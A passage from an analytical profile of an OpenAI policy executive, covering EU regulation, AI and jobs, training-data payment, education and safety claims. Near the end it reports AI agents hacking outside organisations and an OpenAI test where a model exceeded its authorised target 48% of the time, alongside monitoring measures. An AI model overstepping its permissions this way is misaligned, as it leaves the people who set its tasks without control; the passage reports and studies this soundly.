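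OpenAI soon used the Code to argue against rules elsewhere. In an August 2025 letter, it cited its plan to sign the Code when it asked California to avoid duplicating requirements that other democracies already had (OpenAI, 2025). It's reasonable not to make a company prove the same thing twice, but California can't enforce a European code. Relying on one would leave the state dependent on regulators who don't answer to its voters.

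### The call for simpler rules

OpenAI set out its broader requests in *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0* in January 2026, around the end of Gianella's tenure. It argued that overlapping requirements and legal uncertainty could divert resources from safety. It supported the Omnibus, the EU's effort to simplify its digital laws, and proposed a one-year project to align definitions and thresholds across those laws. It also wanted any new law to address a clearly identified gap.

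Aligning definitions is hard to oppose, because using the same word differently in two laws creates work without protecting anyone. Gianella had also asked for harmonised rules at Stripe, although this is a common request from technology companies and Chris Lehane signed the foreword. The risk is that "simplification" also covers delays and exemptions. The provisional Omnibus deal postponed rules for high-risk AI systems that are meant to protect people such as job applicants.

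OpenAI also asked countries to recognise each other's AI safety tests. This would save the company work, as it already cooperates with government testing bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom. Mutual recognition could also give European regulators access to expertise they lack, but they would need enough information to judge whether a foreign test was adequate.

In July 2026, OpenAI still endorsed the Code and asked for "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" rules in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026). By October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers disputed whether the Act covers models still in testing, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

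## What has Gianella said in public about AI?

Gianella describes AI as a general-purpose tool that lets people do more, and he wants governments to give everyone access to it and training in how to use it. He explained this view most fully in a speech and panel discussion at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in Norway on 25 June 2025, and discussed it again in an interview with the magazine Sleek in July 2026. He said more about safety and regulation at a panel in Stockholm in June 2024. He spoke each time as an OpenAI employee, so these statements are better evidence of the case he made for the company than of his private opinions.

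### Jobs and tasks

The IGF session was about AI and the future of work. The official captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *High Level Session 3 Sustainable digital growth* (2025) come with a warning about transcription errors. Digital Watch's *High Level Session 3* (2025) has a cleaner transcript of the speech but attributes some of the other speakers' words to the wrong people.

Gianella compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which people could use for almost anything, but said it was developing much faster. His examples of its uses included vaccine development at Moderna and Sanofi, the Estonian schools agreement, and Amazon GPT, a conservation and health project with the Federal University of the Amazon in Brazil.

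He then argued that small organisations can use the same tools as large ones, and that an entrepreneur can analyse a market or build a prototype without hiring a full technical team. OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to WhatsApp for people with slow internet or basic devices, and had set up 1-800-ChatGPT, a number people could call from a landline.

Countries need people who can develop AI and use it well, as well as access to it, so Gianella asked governments to provide access from primary school onwards, spend more on scientific and technical education, fund AI scholarships, and retrain workers through apprenticeships and vocational courses. Retraining would be useful even if his optimism about jobs turned out to be wrong. Wide access would also bring OpenAI more users, and he used the speech to promote its free-standing training platform, the OpenAI Academy. He said the Academy had trained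 1.4 million people since the start of the year but didn't say what counted as training.

He was less careful with the evidence on growth. He said that AI was already adding to it, and cited a range of 0.2 to 2 percentage points of GDP a year. But he called these figures forecasts, so they aren't evidence that AI has already added to growth. The range also spans a factor of ten.

On jobs, Gianella said that AI today offers "task-level automation, not job-level automation". He gave the example of radiology, where AI helps detect cancer earlier but hospitals still need radiologists, who can use it to see more patients and shorten waiting lists. Similarly, doctors who spend less time on paperwork can spend more time with patients.

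This argument works in medicine because many patients are waiting for care. Ishita Barua, a health AI specialist on the panel, called the gap between the care people need and the care they get a "care debt". The argument is weaker where there is no such backlog. A company that can process its invoices in half the time doesn't have twice as many to process, so it may employ fewer people to do it.

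Juha Heikkilä, an adviser on AI at the European Commission, was more cautious about the total effect. "The jury is out," he said, because studies gave very different estimates. He expected routine work to be most at risk, but thought generative AI had probably increased the number of people affected. He pointed out that job losses tend to be concentrated and visible, while new jobs are spread more widely.

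The moderator, Jonathan Charles, had raised a related problem at the start of the session. The head of an investment bank had told Charles he worried about how junior staff would develop judgement if AI took over much of their work. Automating only some of a profession's tasks could still do it lasting damage if beginners learn from those tasks.

By late 2026, AI could do much larger pieces of office work than the paperwork Gianella had described. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released that September, lists filling in forms, updating customer records, and installing and testing software as tasks the model can do. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations. These are still tasks rather than whole jobs, but a job that consists mostly of such tasks has less left for a person to do. Gianella gave a small example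 when he told Sleek that he now gets many answers in minutes that he once needed from OpenAI's data science team. That team may have moved on to harder questions, or it may need fewer people. Test scores can't show which outcome is more common. That would take data on hiring and pay in the occupations that use AI most. Gianella's distinction between tasks and jobs was a fair description of AI in mid-2025, which is all he claimed, but it is a poor basis for predicting employment.

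### The farmers' chatbot

Digital Green, an organisation that works with farmers, built a chatbot on OpenAI's models to give agricultural advice in countries such as India and Kenya. According to both transcripts, Gianella said that it had cut the cost of advice by a factor of 100, from $35 per farmer to "0.3%" per farmer. A percentage makes no sense as a price, and he almost certainly meant 35 cents, the figure in OpenAI's *Digital Green*.

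The more serious error is that Gianella presented the saving as something that had already happened, when OpenAI had described it as an early estimate of what the chatbot could achieve. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, Digital Green's earlier training videos had already reduced the cost from $35 to $3.50, and the foundation expected AI to bring it down to as little as $0.35. So even if the forecast was right, AI would account for a tenfold saving rather than a hundredfold one.

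The project is nevertheless a reasonable example of automating tasks while keeping jobs. India has more than 400,000 agricultural advisers, but each serves about 650 farmers. Digital Green initially gave the chatbot to advisers rather than farmers, so that a person could catch bad advice before farmers acted on it. One adviser in the state of Bihar said it helped him deal with more farmers' concerns in a day.

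By February 2026, the chatbot had more than a million users in India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil, according to Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026). The number of users doesn't show how much the service costs or whether farmers earn more because of it. The 24% average rise in income that OpenAI cites came from the videos.

### Payment for training data

The actor and producer Joseph Gordon-Levitt made the sharpest challenge to AI companies at the IGF. He admired tools that would let a child in a suburb make a film without a Hollywood budget, but said companies had trained the tools on videos by millions of people without asking or paying those people. He expected the same to happen to teachers, engineers, architects and anyone else who delivers work digitally.

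Gordon-Levitt proposed that people should have an economic stake in the data they produce, and that companies should need their consent to use it. He was fine with AI companies making money but objected to the contributors getting none of it. He argued that people would have less reason to do good work if companies could take it for free.

Charles then turned to OpenAI. Gianella acknowledged a question about the right balance of economic value and said everyone was still learning. He went on to talk about access, about using AI to learn new skills, and about how different industries were dealing with the technology. He took no position on consent or payment.

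Access and retraining might help a film-maker find other work, but they don't address whether a company should have paid to use the films. Gianella could have made a better reply by pointing out that dividing money among millions of contributors would be difficult and that each video adds very little to a model. He could also have mentioned that the AI Act will require developers to summarise their training content, which partly meets Gordon-Levitt's complaint that they keep it secret. Gordon-Levitt had noted that creators were suing AI companies, so Gianella may have been cautious for legal reasons.

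Tomas Norvoll, a state secretary at Norway's trade ministry, spoke next and was more direct. He said that people should own the data they create and the data about them, and that countries would have to work out a system of ownership together.

### Learning with AI

Barua challenged Gianella's optimism about education. People increasingly read summaries instead of full texts, she said, and get a polished paragraph by typing in a few keywords. "Where is learning in that?" she asked. She understands a subject only after she has written about it, failed and revised, so a tool that does the writing can take away the thinking as well. Heikkilä had a similar worry about skills that people stop practising, such as reading maps.

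Gianella said that OpenAI had a team of education specialists studying how students and teachers adapt its tools so that the tools don't immediately give the answer. Such a tool would question a student's reasoning and encourage critical thinking. He hoped that people would use AI to think about a wider range of things.

This is a good but partial answer. A tutor that asks questions is clearly better for learning than one that hands over an essay, but a student with homework due in the morning can switch to an ordinary chatbot. The design therefore helps most where a teacher controls which tool the class uses. Gianella offered no results at the IGF, and studies like the one planned in Estonia are needed to test whether the design works.

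### Safety and regulation

Gianella spoke briefly about safety at the IGF. He said that all of OpenAI's work started with a strong commitment to it, and gave the company's Preparedness Framework and system cards as examples.

Both are OpenAI's own documents, so the company can change them. In August 2026 it was rewriting the framework after a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Revising safety rules after an incident is sensible, but it also shows that the version Gianella relied on in 2025 was not enough.

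He also claimed that OpenAI was the "first to develop" system cards, according to the official captions, or the "first to publish detailed" ones, according to Digital Watch's transcript. The broader claim, that OpenAI developed them first, is wrong. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed system cards at Meta on 22 February 2022. A day later, Meta published its "inaugural AI System Card", which explained how Instagram ranks posts (Meta, *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work*, 2022).

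OpenAI began previewing its image generator DALL·E 2 that April, according to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), and published a system card for it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) that it took inspiration from "the concepts of model cards and system cards". *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper on AI documentation, also credits Meta with formalising the idea.

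Meta's card was a pilot that explained a ranking system to ordinary users, while OpenAI's cards report on tests for harmful behaviour. So although OpenAI didn't come up with the concept, it may have been the first to publish detailed cards about such tests.

Gianella had discussed safety in more depth a year earlier in Billion Dollar Moves' *Beyond ChatGPT* (2024), a podcast recording of a panel at a Stockholm meeting for family offices, firms that invest the money of wealthy families. The show notes quote him saying "I'm not worried" about AI, but those words are not in the transcript, so they are best ignored.

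He mainly argued that people wrongly treat capability and safety as alternatives. He thought that making models more capable, while learning more about how they work internally, would also make them safer. This is partly right, because a model that understands an instruction better is less likely to do the wrong thing by mistake. But a more capable model can also do more damage when something goes wrong. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI rated a model, Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

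Gianella also defended releasing models early. The panel's moderator, Sarah Chen-Spellings, said that Dorothy Chou of Google DeepMind had thought OpenAI released its technology too soon. He replied that wide use helps people learn what the models are bad at and report biases and false answers, which leads to better-informed discussions with regulators. This approach, called "iterative deployment", also came up on his Slush panel in 2023. It uncovers problems that a laboratory would miss, but the public has to put up with them until the company fixes them.

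He made an exception for Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The company had demonstrated it but not yet released it as a product, and was talking to film-makers and artists about how to introduce it.

Gianella also discussed the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. He gave the example of someone asking a chatbot for help with their mental health. Making the model refuse would be the easiest way to avoid liability, but he thought it might be better for it to respond with empathy and direct the person to reliable information. He said OpenAI had published the document so that the public could debate such choices. Outsiders can criticise the published rules, but OpenAI still sets them.

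Gianella said that if models reached the level of a PhD in most fields, elected leaders should have a say in the economic and social consequences. For present harms, he emphasised existing laws. OpenAI later took a similar approach in Brussels.

His most concrete proposal was for regulation to encourage outside testing of models. OpenAI already hired experts to look for dangerous behaviour, but these experts became harder to find as the models improved. He argued that rules creating demand for such testing would attract investment and help hold companies like his own accountable. This was a stronger position than the one he took at the IGF, because an outside tester can contradict the company.

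### The 2026 interview

Gianella had moved to the business side of OpenAI by the time he spoke to Sleek. The interview is friendly, with few follow-up questions and pictures supplied by the company. Much of it is practical advice. He thought many people still used AI as they had a year or two earlier, and suggested giving it work to do instead of only using it to search for information. He also described a friend who talked to ChatGPT on his 45-minute drive to work instead of listening to podcasts, because he could ask it questions.

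He hoped that AI would make many jobs more attractive by removing the parts that hadn't drawn people to the work. A teacher who spends less time preparing materials can pay more attention to students, and a person with a creative idea can test it without much money or technical skill. He called this the "democratisation of intelligence". He also mentioned that an OpenAI model had solved a mathematical problem that no human had solved. By September, Astra had helped to solve several long-standing open problems.

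Asked about hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, Gianella said they were "much more of a 2025 problem than a 2026 problem". He added that they had not disappeared, but that models now often look things up instead of answering from memory, which makes it easier for people to see where information comes from. OpenAI was still testing for hallucinations after the interview. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) both have a section on them that covers cases flagged by users. Continued testing doesn't rule out a large improvement, and user reports can't show how often hallucinations occur in everyday use. A proper check would put the same questions to models from both years. Gianella is probably right that hallucinations have become less of a problem, but calling them a 2025 problem could encourage people to check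 answers less carefully. That matters especially for health questions, which he said people were already bringing to ChatGPT.

Gianella also said that people should "always feel in control" and that AI should be a tool for their goals, "not something with goals of its own". OpenAI's own tests show that this is hard to guarantee. After the Hugging Face incident, it built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when run without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. A model that breaks limits to finish an assigned task doesn't necessarily have goals of its own, but the person who set the task is no longer fully in control. Astra's result supports Gianella's argument that more capable models can be safer, although it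 comes from one test that OpenAI designed around a known failure. OpenAI evidently doesn't rely only on models behaving well, since its new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, as Constantin reported.
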